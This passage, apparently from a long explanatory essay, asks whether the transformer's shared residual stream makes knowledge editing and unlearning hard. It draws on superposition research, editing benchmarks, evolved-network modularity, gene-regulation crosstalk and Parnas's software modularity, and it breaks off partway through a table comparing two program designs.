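# Does the transformer's shared residual stream prevent local editing and unlearning?

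## What the residual stream is and what a local edit requires

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A model learns many facts and skills from text during training, and its developers often want to change a few of them afterwards because a fact is out of date or the model has learned something dangerous. Knowledge editing means changing a chosen fact in a trained model through a small, targeted change to its weights. Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge or a chosen ability from the model without retraining it from scratch. Both run into similar problems: answers to unrelated questions change, facts that should follow from the edit stay the same, and knowledge that seemed to be gone comes back after a little more training.

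A transformer's layers all work on a single shared vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Explaining the difficulty of local edits by this design conflates several properties of transformers that need not occur together, though it sounds plausible that no part of a model can change on its own if every part reads from and writes to the same place.

### The stream as a running sum

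A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model converts the last token's final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same from prompt to prompt. The model uses them to compute other numbers, called activations, afresh for each prompt. An edit changes weights, which changes the activations and answers.

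Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between token positions, so the vector at the end of a sentence can include information that earlier layers computed at the sentence's subject. The MLP block works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the incoming vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

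In a plain layered network, a layer's output replaces its input. In a transformer, the block adds its output to its input:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Here x(l) is the vector at one token position just before block l, and f stands for whatever that block computes (an attention block also uses the vectors at earlier positions). Applying the rule again and again gives the vector after L blocks as a sum:

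x(L) = x(0) + f₀(x(0)) + f₁(x(1)) + … + f₍L−1₎(x(L−1))

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer communicates through it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, still describes the transformer this way. Both works leave out the rescaling of the vector before each block, on the grounds that most of it folds into the neighbouring weights.

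A block reads from the residual stream by multiplying the stream by a weight matrix, and it writes by multiplying its own result by a second matrix and adding the product to the stream. A single MLP neuron has one reading direction and one writing direction. Its input is the dot product of the stream with the reading direction, and its output is a multiple of the writing direction. Multiplying a later block's reading matrix by an earlier block's writing matrix gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which describe how strongly the two layers are connected, even when they are far apart. The architecture connects every pair of layers this way, though training can bring a connection's strength close to zero.

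The stream has many dimensions, so blocks can still write to different subspaces without interfering with each other. An attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention block, often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that don't overlap. A block's output stays in its subspace until a later block cancels it by writing the negative.

The stream has limited room, though. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. With a stream of 4,096 dimensions, that makes 16,384 neurons per layer. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 410,000 neurons have written to the stream, or 100 for each dimension, and as many have yet to read from it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons free up space by removing what they detect, since their writing direction points nearly opposite to their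 reading direction. But these neurons may do this under special conditions and serve another purpose. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) warn in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that the subspaces used as channels may also overlap, with no clear geometric boundary between them.

The individual coordinates of the stream should have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole vector, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. In trained models, however, the coordinates are special, and Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally traces this to Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights in training. This is an example of how a feature of the stream that looks architectural can come from training.

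### Superposition

Researchers often use "feature" for a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this is a question" or "this is about dogs", and they usually picture each feature as a direction in the stream. A vector then holds several features at once as a weighted sum of their directions. A space of d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more than d features by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, an unwanted effect of one feature on another.

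The smallest interesting case fits in a plane. Take three directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two directions is −1/2. To store a feature, the network adds the feature's direction to the vector. To read the feature, it takes the dot product of the vector with that direction and applies ReLU.

| Active features | Stored vector | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
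|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference and the feature is read perfectly. When two are active, the right two are read but at half strength, and when all three are active, all are lost. The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning few are active at any moment. It is also the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions.

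Whether a network uses superposition depends on its data. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These networks had no residual stream, so superposition does not require one.

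In a real model the overlaps are much smaller, because the space has many more dimensions. The dot product of two random directions in d dimensions is a sum of d terms, each of size about 1/d and as likely to be negative as positive. These terms mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about √d × 1/d, or 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 1/64, so one other active feature typically shifts a feature's reading by less than 2%. But the shifts add up. With 100 other features active and their shifts random in sign, the typical error is √100 × 1/64, or about 16% of the signal. If all the shifts had the same sign, the error would be larger than the signal.

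No arrangement of directions does much better than a random one. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) use the Welch bound, which says that the largest overlap among n directions in d dimensions is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For the triangle (n = 3, d = 2), this gives exactly 1/2. When n is much larger than d, it is about 1/√d again. They also found that the squared overlaps between the output vectors for different tokens shrink roughly as 1/d across four families of open models.

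The picture of features as random directions needs two corrections. The first is that related features do not behave like random directions, though unrelated ones may. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models align the directions of related concepts, which lets those concepts share information, although it tested only a fairly small set of features for which human ratings existed. The figure of 1/64 is therefore a baseline for the overlap between unrelated features. The overlap can be far larger between related features, where an editor is most likely to see damage.

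A feature's writing and reading directions also need not be the same. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that interference depends on the overlap between one feature's writing direction and another's reading direction. Suppose a model writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), which are far from perpendicular. If it reads "cat" with (1, −1) and "happy" with (0, 1), each reading picks up its own feature at full strength and the other not at all. Such directions always exist for two features in two dimensions. With many more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, roughly k² log m dimensions are enough to keep interference small, and nearly that many are necessary. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially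 with the width of the stream, but the width needed grows roughly as the square of k.

How far this holds in large models remains open. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the output vectors have to overlap. But Barez and colleagues still treat superposition of concepts inside the model as a hypothesis. Part of the evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but that can happen even in a network with enough neurons to represent each thing separately.

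An edit's side effects depend on two overlaps, one between patterns of neuron activity and one between directions in the residual stream. Suppose an edit makes a small change to an MLP block's writing matrix, so that the pattern of neuron activity that goes with the edited fact adds an extra vector v to the stream. Another prompt whose pattern overlaps with that one by a tenth will add a tenth of v. Any later block whose reading direction overlaps with v will then pick up a share of that tenth. The side effect on any one reading is the product of the two overlaps. An edit can therefore misfire because two subjects produce similar neuron activity, however much room the stream has.

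### What an edit has to achieve

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives the three standard tests. The edited model must return the new answer to the question used for the edit (reliability), return it for other wordings of that question (generalization), and keep its answers to unrelated questions the same (locality).

These tests miss what follows from the edit. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a good example about the country where jazz began. Suppose an edit changes that country to France. The model should now say that France created jazz, and still say that the drummer Hamid Drake plays jazz. It should also answer France when asked where the music Drake plays began, although nobody edited any fact about Drake. This is a ripple effect, a change in other facts that the edit logically requires. If the model could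 no longer say what Drake plays, that would be a side effect, a change in facts the edit should have left alone. A successful local edit must therefore change the answers to some distant questions and leave the answers to some closer ones unchanged, but nothing guarantees that distance inside the model matches the logical connections between facts.

The edit must also survive fine-tuning, because developers routinely train an edited model further on new data. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method and fine-tuning method, using open models released between 2019 and 2024. Most edits became less effective after fine-tuning, some of them sharply. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, a method that tries to confine its changes to directions existing knowledge does not use, a light form of fine-tuning cut the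 success rate from 93% to 50%. But after 1,000 edits to GPT-J with another method, MEMIT, full fine-tuning lowered it only from 99.1% to 98.7%. Since all these models have a residual stream, such different results suggest that the editing method and the details of training matter a good deal.

They also found that fine-tuning only the layers the edit had not touched removed more edits than fine-tuning all layers. The edited weights had not changed, but the edit stopped working because its effect depended on what the surrounding layers wrote and read. This would happen in any deep network, with or without a shared stream, because later layers always depend on earlier ones.

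Unlearning has the same requirements with the last one reversed, meaning that the old knowledge must not come back. In a relearning test, testers train the model further and see how fast the removed knowledge returns. This helps to distinguish erasure, where the knowledge is gone from the weights, from suppression, where it is still there but does not reach the output.

### Three things "localized" can mean

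People who argue about whether a model stores a fact "in one place" often have different tests in mind.

A fact may be readable from a few units. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* by training simple classifiers to detect properties of the text from only k neurons. They tried more than 100 properties in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Some middle-layer neurons seemed to represent only one property, such as whether the text is Python code. In the early layers, recognizing a phrase like "social security" took a combination of neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases.

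A fact may also depend causally on a few units. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and checking whether the answer changes. A unit that passes the reading test can still fail this one, for example when the model holds the same information in two places and can use either. Wattenberg and Viégas mention several reports in which the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour differed from the best direction for controlling it. They suggest that attention could cause this by copying a feature from one token to the next in altered form, so that one concept has several directions with different effects.

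Or a fact may be editable through a few weights. This is what an editor cares about, and neither of the other tests establishes it. An edit can succeed at a site that never held the fact by overriding the answer later in the computation, but it may then be less durable. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survive fine-tuning worse than facts learned in the original training, and suggests this may be because the edit sits in one layer while ordinary knowledge spreads over several. If that is right, the requirements for a local edit are in tension, because narrower changes are easier for later training to erase.

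### Hewitt's objection

Much of the interest in the residual stream rests on its being "linear", and the computer scientist John Hewitt thinks the word promises too much. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear with respect to. The vector at a late layer is indeed the sum of all earlier contributions, each with weight 1. But suppose someone adds a vector v to the stream halfway up. The late vector does not simply become the old one plus v, because every block after that point now receives a different input and, being nonlinear, responds in ways that no simple formula predicts:

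new x(L) = old x(L) + v + (changes in the output of every later block)

The bracket can be larger than v, and it can cancel v.

Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same way, because its late vector is also a weighted sum of the layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the others. If that counts as deep linearity, every neural network has it. The linear step at the start of each block is also weak evidence of deep linearity, since a function that starts with a matrix multiplication can do almost anything afterwards.

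This point about linearity seems right, and it limits what the arithmetic above shows. An overlap of 1/64 measures how much an edit disturbs a later block's reading of the stream. The final damage may be smaller if the nonlinear steps filter the disturbance out, or much larger if they amplify it. Only tests on real models can show which happens. Hewitt accepts that the additive updates are interesting and that adding a vector to the stream often changes behaviour in the intended way, but objects to treating the architecture as a guarantee that it will.

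The objection does not apply to sharing, which is a different property. In a plain chain of layers, what the third layer writes can reach the eighth only through the four layers in between, any of which may discard it. In a transformer, the eighth layer reads a sum that still contains what the third layer wrote, unless something has cancelled it. This contribution is the term v on its own in the formula above, which a plain chain does not have. An edit to one layer therefore reaches every later layer directly, whether or not any of the computation is linear.

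### Four suspects

With linearity set aside, the charge against the residual stream divides into four claims, which call for different remedies.

The sharing hypothesis is that edits affect more than their targets because so many blocks read and write the same vector. If this is true, giving groups of blocks private channels should reduce these side effects, even with the same total width and training.

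Addition is a narrower property than sharing. Layers could share information without adding their outputs, either by overwriting a common vector or by storing their outputs side by side where every layer can read them. Transformer layers add their outputs into one sum, and no layer reading that sum can recover the separate contributions exactly. If addition is what makes local editing difficult, storing the outputs separately should help, even if every layer can still read all of them.

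If interference came simply from having too many features for the residual stream's width, wider models should be easier to edit. The gain would be slow, because with overlaps of 1/√d, where d is the width, halving them takes four times the width. Overlap that is harmless in a single edit might still accumulate over thousands of edits.

The remaining possible cause is training. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and nothing in that objective rewards it for keeping facts separate. Barez and colleagues describe superposition as a result of training that the architecture permits, not an inevitable property of deep networks. On this view, the same stream could hold well-separated knowledge if training rewarded it.

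Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, proved for a simplified model that the unwanted effect of changing one feature has an upper limit, which falls as the average squared overlap between features falls. They then tried to reduce overlap in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They inserted a sparse autoencoder halfway up its 26 layers. This component rewrites the stream as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 65,536. They trained the dictionary with a penalty on overlapping directions, then fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. Overlap was highest without the penalty and fell steadily with it, while accuracy on school mathematics problems held up. Swapping one feature for another also disturbed the model's reasoning less with the penalty. In one example, they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one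 linked to the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman but still got the sum right.

The stream in that experiment was as shared, additive and narrow as before, so at least part of the overlap came from training. It is less clear how much of the editing problem this explains, because the researchers changed activations while the model was running, not the stored facts, and they tested one small model on one kind of task. It is also possible that the editing method was poor and that none of the four suspected causes is to blame. A failed edit is evidence against a model's architecture only if better methods also fail on that model.

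## Biology: evolved networks and signals that share a cell

Living things have many parts that can change separately, although nobody designed them that way. A mutation can lengthen a bird's beak without harming its liver. By contrast, small networks produced by simulated evolution tend to have parts that all affect one another. These networks have no residual stream, so the stream can't be the cause, and the conditions that make their parts more independent are evidence about the role of training. Cells also have a shared channel, because the molecules that switch genes on and off diffuse through the same space and can bind to the wrong gene.

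### Measuring modularity

A module is a part whose inside can change with little effect on other parts, because few connections cross its boundary. Biologists often score a network's modularity with a number called Q. They divide the nodes into groups and compare the share of connections that lie inside groups with the share that random wiring would give:

Q = sum over all groups of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

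Here L is the number of connections in the network, l is the number of those inside the group, and d is the number of connection ends at the group's nodes. The network's score is the highest Q of any division.

Two triangles joined by a single connection have seven connections in total, three of them inside each triangle. Each triangle has seven of the 14 connection ends, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Without the connection between the triangles, Q would be 0.5. If all six nodes were connected to each other, no division would score above 0.

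That last case shows why Q is awkward for transformers. Every block can read what every earlier block wrote, so a diagram of the possible connections links every pair of blocks and scores 0, whatever the model has learned. A useful score would have to account for the strength of each connection, for example by using the virtual weights between layers.

Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, is the closest biological equivalent of an edit's side effects, because a mutation that improves one trait may harm another. Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011), in *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, evolved neural networks of 4 to 19 nodes to reproduce curves of varying difficulty. The harder curves led to restricted pleiotropy, where a mutation affects only some of the traits under selection. The drawback was that selection then had more independent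 traits to maintain.

In these networks, every node received the output of every earlier node, yet some mutations evidently still had limited effects. But each node had an independent weight for each earlier node, whereas a neuron in a transformer has to apply one reading direction to the sum of all earlier outputs.

### Why tangled solutions usually win

*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) gives two reasons why modularity helps a lineage adapt. A change inside one module need not disturb the others, and evolution can combine existing modules into something new. But an organism gains nothing from its descendants' ability to adapt quickly, so selection for that ability is indirect and may be too weak to explain the modularity found in nature. This selection also can't start until a network is modular enough to adapt faster.

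Selection for present performance often works against modules. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reports that non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually fitter. A simulation that starts from a modular solution soon evolves away from it, because there are so many ways to add a connection between two modules that at least one such connection nearly always improves fitness.

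Their model is simple enough to work through by hand. A 2×2 table of weights turns two inputs into two outputs, and each row gives one output's weights on the two inputs. The first goal is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1), which any table does if each of its rows adds up to 1. The second is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). Fitness falls as the error grows and, much more slowly, as the sum of the squared weights grows.

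| Rows of the table | Meets first goal | Meets second goal | Sum of squared weights | Connections used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | yes | yes | 2 | 2 |
| (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2) | yes | no | 1 | 4 |
| (1/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2) | no | yes | 1 | 4 |

The table in the top row is modular because each output depends on only one input. Under the first goal alone, the mixed table in the second row is fitter, since two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. But if the goal keeps switching between the first and the second, the modular table does better because only it meets both goals. When the switching stops, the weights drift back to a mixed table.

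Nadav Kashtan and colleagues use the term "modularly varying goals" for goals that change but keep the same subproblems. Their work builds on simulations that Kashtan and Uri Alon published in 2005. In one example, a logic circuit had to compute whether x differs from y *and* w differs from z. When that goal stayed fixed, evolution typically produced a small, tangled circuit, in this case with 10 gates. When the goal switched between "and" and "or" every 20 generations, the evolved circuit had 11 gates in three modules. Two modules made the comparisons, and the third combined the results and changed with the goal.

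### The retina experiments

Kashtan and Alon also used a task that has since become a standard test. A small neural network receives eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and certain patterns on each side count as objects. The network must determine whether there is an object on both sides. The natural modular solution is to examine each side separately and then combine the two answers. In the 2005 simulations, a fixed goal again produced non-modular networks, while a goal that switched between "both sides" and "either side" produced modular ones.

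The effect may be fragile, however. Citing earlier work, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) note in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* that it appears only at certain rates of change and can fail to appear in other types of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) modeled gene networks with alternating targets and found that modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters. The evidence from nature is also disputed. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) linked variable habitats to more modular metabolism in bacteria, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) questioned this link.

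Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested an approach that does not need a changing environment. They kept the retina goal fixed and penalized connections, which a brain has to build, maintain and power. One set of networks evolved for performance alone, and the other for both performance and a low summed squared length of all connections, though the length penalty affected selection only a quarter of the time. Each version had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

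| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of the 256 patterns answered correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 3 for cost-trained networks against 65 without a cost | see left |

The last row covers only networks that already performed perfectly. Those that had evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to adapt to the new goal, and those evolved without one needed 65. When the goal changed from "either side" to "both sides" instead, the medians were 12 and 222.5. Basing the cost on the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results, but replacing the cost with a random number did not.

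Clune and colleagues also mapped the best network they could find at each level of cost and modularity. Perfect networks existed almost everywhere on the map, including at high cost and low modularity. Selection for performance alone therefore has no reason to leave the tangled region, but a connection cost pushes networks out of it, because the cheapest perfect networks are modular. The 2×2 example shows why the type of cost matters. Squared weights favour the mixed table, but a cost on the number of connections favours the modular one, which uses two connections instead of four. (A table in which both outputs copy the first input also uses two, so such a cost does not guarantee modules.)

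Modularity can evolve without changing goals or a penalty on connections. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner selected simulated gene networks for one pattern of gene activity, then for a second pattern as well while still requiring the first. Modularity rose in most of 200 populations when the patterns shared the state of some genes and differed in others. Connections between the shared genes and the rest interfered with producing both patterns, so selection removed them. When the two patterns differed in every gene, modularity did not rise. In each of these cases, unwanted connections were harmful or penalized at the time, and selection did not reward networks for being easy to change later.

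### Modules and forgetting

An editor wants a network to keep its old knowledge as well as adapt faster. Ellefsen and colleagues tested this with simulated animals that had to learn which foods were poisonous. Summer and winter had different foods, and the seasons alternated for three years, so an animal that forgot the summer foods during winter had to learn them again. A connection cost raised median modularity (Q) only from 0.20 to 0.25, but it raised performance from 0.78 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect and an animal that eats everything scores 0.5.

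To check that memory explained the gain, Ellefsen and colleagues erased what the animals had learned at every change of season. Networks with and without a connection cost then both scored 0.91. Those without the cost did better than when they could remember, presumably because old and new learning no longer interfered. It is less certain that modularity was responsible for the gain, because the connection cost also cut the median number of connections from 82 to 35.5, and they could not rule out that having fewer connections reduces forgetting by itself.

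The networks contained neurons that could turn learning up or down at particular connections. Without these neurons, the connection cost still made networks more modular (0.33 against 0.26) but hardly changed their performance (0.72 against 0.70). Separate modules seem to be of little use if they all keep learning all the time. The equivalent for a language model would be editing a perfectly modular network with a method that changes weights in every module.

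### Crosstalk between genes

Unlike the retina networks, cells have a shared channel. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off by binding to short stretches of DNA near those genes, called binding sites. A cell contains many kinds of transcription factor at once, and each can also bind to sites that resemble its own. Biologists call the resulting errors crosstalk.

Friedlander, Prizak and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic limits to gene regulation by global crosstalk*, calculated how far a cell could reduce these errors. Their basic model has M genes, each with one binding site and its own factor. At any time the cell needs A of the genes to be active, so it produces only those genes' factors. A site can hold the right factor, a wrong one or nothing, and a wrong factor binds less readily the more its preferred sequence differs from the site's. An error occurs when a gene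 that should be on lacks its own factor, or when a wrong factor switches on a gene that should be off.

Producing more of every factor reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. At the best concentration, the share of genes in error is approximately

X = (A/M) × [ 2√(S(M − A)) − S(M − A) ]

where S is the average similarity between binding sites, from almost 0 for very different sites to 1 for identical ones. With 5,000 genes, half of them active, and S at about 0.000028, a typical value for animals, S(M − A) is 0.069 and X is about 0.23. Nearly a quarter of the genes would be in error even if the cell adjusted its concentrations perfectly. For 20,000 genes, Friedlander and colleagues expect more than 40%.

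This resembles superposition, with transcription factors in place of writing directions and binding sites in place of reading directions. Small overlaps add up, and making one site more distinctive leaves the others more alike. The parallel also helps separate two possible causes of interference, addition and imperfect recognition. Transcription factors interfere with each other even though they stay separate molecules and are never summed, so imperfect recognition is enough to cause interference in a shared channel without addition.

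Lengthening a cell's binding sites reduces their similarity much faster than widening a transformer's residual stream reduces overlap. If sites are random sequences and each mismatch weakens binding by three units of thermal energy, each added DNA letter multiplies a site's similarity to other sites by 1/4 + (3/4)e⁻³, or about 0.29. Halving the typical overlap in the residual stream requires four times the width. But evolution seems to keep binding sites in animals and plants at around 10 letters. Bacteria have longer sites and fewer genes, and their crosstalk in the model is 1 to 10%.

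Friedlander and colleagues point out that a cell can always protect any single gene, for example by producing more of its factor. But the extra molecules also bind to other genes' sites, so the problem appears only when all genes are considered together. Something similar could happen when an editor forces a new fact into a model with a large change to its weights. The edit would work but slightly damage the model's recall of many other facts, and a test of a few unrelated questions might miss the damage.

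Several obvious remedies turned out to be weak in the model:

- A general repressor, which makes all genes harder to switch on, did not lower the minimum error at all.
- Giving each gene its own repressor cut crosstalk by about 35% if the repressor and the activator competed for the same place. If both could bind at once, the gain was about 10% and required some 20,000 times as much of the factors.
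- Factors that help each other bind reduced crosstalk substantially, but only if they did so exclusively at the right sites. Most known mechanisms also work at wrong ones.

Each added part creates new opportunities for wrong binding. But Grah and Friedlander (2020), in *The relation between crosstalk and gene regulation form revisited*, found that crosstalk does not simply rise or fall as more regulators become available.

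Cells have other options, which Friedlander and colleagues suggest but do not test in this model. A cell can permanently silence genes it never needs, confine gene activity to particular compartments, or use energy to check a match more than once. Compartments are the closest equivalent to dividing the residual stream into private channels. Silencing has no clear counterpart in a transformer, because every block reads the stream at every token.

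Genes also have separate control regions. A mutation in one gene's binding site changes how that gene responds, while a mutation in a transcription factor can affect every gene the factor controls. Similarly, changing a transformer neuron's reading direction directly affects only that neuron, but changing what a block writes affects every later block that reads it. In both systems, the effects of the narrower change can still spread, because the altered neuron writes to the stream and the altered gene may code for a transcription factor.

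These results come from a mathematical model, and crosstalk is hard to measure directly in living cells. The model is a reason to take the sharing hypothesis seriously, but only when sharing is combined with limited binding specificity. If the binding sites were distinct enough, the same shared cell would have almost no crosstalk.

### From evolution to gradient descent

Ordinary training does not penalize connections through the residual stream. The stream already links every pair of layers, so a new dependency between two of them requires only a change in existing weights. Ordinary training also does not reward a model for keeping facts separate, although *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that confines chosen abilities to one part of a network.

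Gradient descent, however, adjusts all weights together in the direction that reduces the error, while evolution works by random mutation and selection. The retina networks are also tiny compared with a language model. But the solvable model of Kashtan and colleagues resembles ordinary training in two ways. Its weights move up the slope of fitness, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed, and its squared penalty on large weights is the same as weight decay, which is commonly used in training.

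In the model, alternating very quickly between the two goals is equivalent to training on both at once, and this still favours the modular table. A language model's training text recombines the same facts and skills in many ways, which gives some reason to hope that training on it also favours modules.

But the 2×2 table has no hidden layers, and a deeper network can compute a perfectly modular function by mixing its inputs in early layers and separating them again in later ones. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, showed this by training networks with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. Gradient descent found mixed solutions even though the inputs varied independently.

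Modules appeared when they added noise that grew with each unit's activity. Noise of constant size had no such effect, and their analysis of a network with one hidden layer explains why. The average extra error from noise is proportional to

sum over all connections of (outgoing weight)² × |activity of the sending unit|^α

With constant noise, α is 0, the activity term drops out, and the expression is ordinary weight decay. Rotating the signals so that each unit carries a blend of them doesn't change its value, so mixing isn't penalized. With α at 1 or 2, the penalty depends on how active each unit is, and networks with nonlinear units learned to keep the four signals apart. The same penalty also works without noise. But the amount of data needed to find the modules grew exponentially with the number of separate inputs, which is discouraging for a model that has to hold millions of facts.

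Penalizing connections also produces modularity under gradient-based training. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), modularity rose steadily with the strength of a penalty on long connections. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes small networks that learned to steer an agent by trial and error. A penalty on connections split them into one module for horizontal movement and one for vertical, though performance collapsed when the penalty became too high. Imposing modular wiring directly may be less useful. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) argues that in a model without a wiring budget, such wiring constrains the model without the pressure that would make it beneficial. If so, dividing a transformer's residual stream could make the model worse without making its knowledge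 much more modular.

Mixed units do not necessarily make knowledge hard to edit. If a network only rotates its signals, every unit looks mixed, but the signals still lie at right angles to each other. An editor who knows the signals' directions could change one signal without changing the others. Q would not show this, because it is calculated from the connections between units and not from the directions of signals.

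### Scarce channels or scarce modules

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023), in *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, starts from a different picture of a network before training. Wentworth contrasts systems where modules are scarce with systems where channels are scarce. His example of scarce modules is twelve people sharing a tiny house, where everybody knows what everybody else is doing and privacy takes effort. His example of scarce channels is a few hundred fur trappers spread out over half of Montana, where privacy takes no effort but communication does.

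Wentworth hypothesizes that brains and neural networks typically start out like the trappers. A randomly initialized network discards nearly all information by default, and a channel between two distant parts forms only if training adjusts every piece along the way. Channels should therefore be few and narrow, and carry only information useful for the task. Wentworth offers this as an intuitive story and does not try to prove it. If this held for transformers, signals would be separate by default, and any tangling between them would need an explanation.

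A commenter called MadHatter objected that a transformer looks more like the house. At initialization, each attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over all earlier tokens, so shifting the vector at any point slightly changes every later vector that can depend on it. Wentworth replied that the number of independent changes that get through matters, not how widely they spread. If many different changes upstream all produced roughly the same change downstream, there would be only one channel.

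MadHatter then measured how small changes to the first vector in the stream affect the last, for a token near the end of a long input and for a pair of tokens two places apart. Many directions of change had almost no effect, but many others had effects not far below the strongest. These results suggest far more than a handful of channels, though the test was small and MadHatter noted that a proper answer would need many more tokens. A large number of channels is unsurprising because the stream is additive, so the first vector is one of the terms in the last.

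Two other commenters had doubts that don't depend on the residual stream. Erik Jenner pointed out that a random network can preserve all the information in its input if its layers are wide enough and its nonlinear steps are reversible, though the information is hard to use. Wentworth largely agreed. Lucius Bushnaq argued that a transformer or a plain multi-layer network can bring any two inputs together by changing only two parameters, so new channels would be easy to create.

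For transformers, the objection seems stronger than the hypothesis. Wentworth accepted that in a system where modules are scarce, a part needs a lot of selection pressure to do the same thing in many settings. But the dispute was about networks before training, and editing applies to trained ones. MadHatter thought scarce channels fit trained transformers better than untrained ones, which would mean that training closes many of the connections the architecture leaves open.

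## Software: programs whose parts share data

Programmers decide where to divide a program and what its parts share, which nobody does for an evolved network or a trained model. Software therefore lets researchers compare two programs that do the same job and differ only in how much their parts depend on each other, a comparison rarely possible in biology. Some software also sends everything through one shared channel and is still easy to change piece by piece, which is some evidence against the sharing hypothesis.

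### Two designs for the same index

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small program that lets readers look up a line of text by any of its words. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, which gives all the line's "circular shifts". It then sorts the shifts from all lines alphabetically. For the line "green tea cake", it prints "cake green tea", "green tea cake" and "tea cake green".

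The first design has one part for each step. The input part reads the lines into memory and packs four characters into each machine word. The shifter makes a table of each shift's line number and starting address. The alphabetizer sorts this table, the output part prints the shifts, and a master control runs the other four in order. The parts work directly on the data in memory, so they all depend on its layout.

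The second design adds a part called line storage, and only this part depends on how the program stores the lines. Any other part that needs the third character of the second word in line 5 gets it by calling the function CHAR(5, 2, 3). The shifter provides a similar function for the shifts, and the alphabetizer provides one that returns the position of, say, the shift that comes tenth in alphabetical order.

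Parnas listed five decisions that a programmer might later want to change:

| Change | Parts to rewrite in the first design | Parts to rewrite in the second design |
|---|---|---|
| Read a different input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all lines in memory | All five | Line storage |
| Stop packing four characters into a word | All five | Line storage |
| Write the shifts out in full instead of recording where they start | Shifter, alphabetizer, output | Shifter |
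| Sort on demand instead of all at once | Alphabetizer, output | Alphabetizer |

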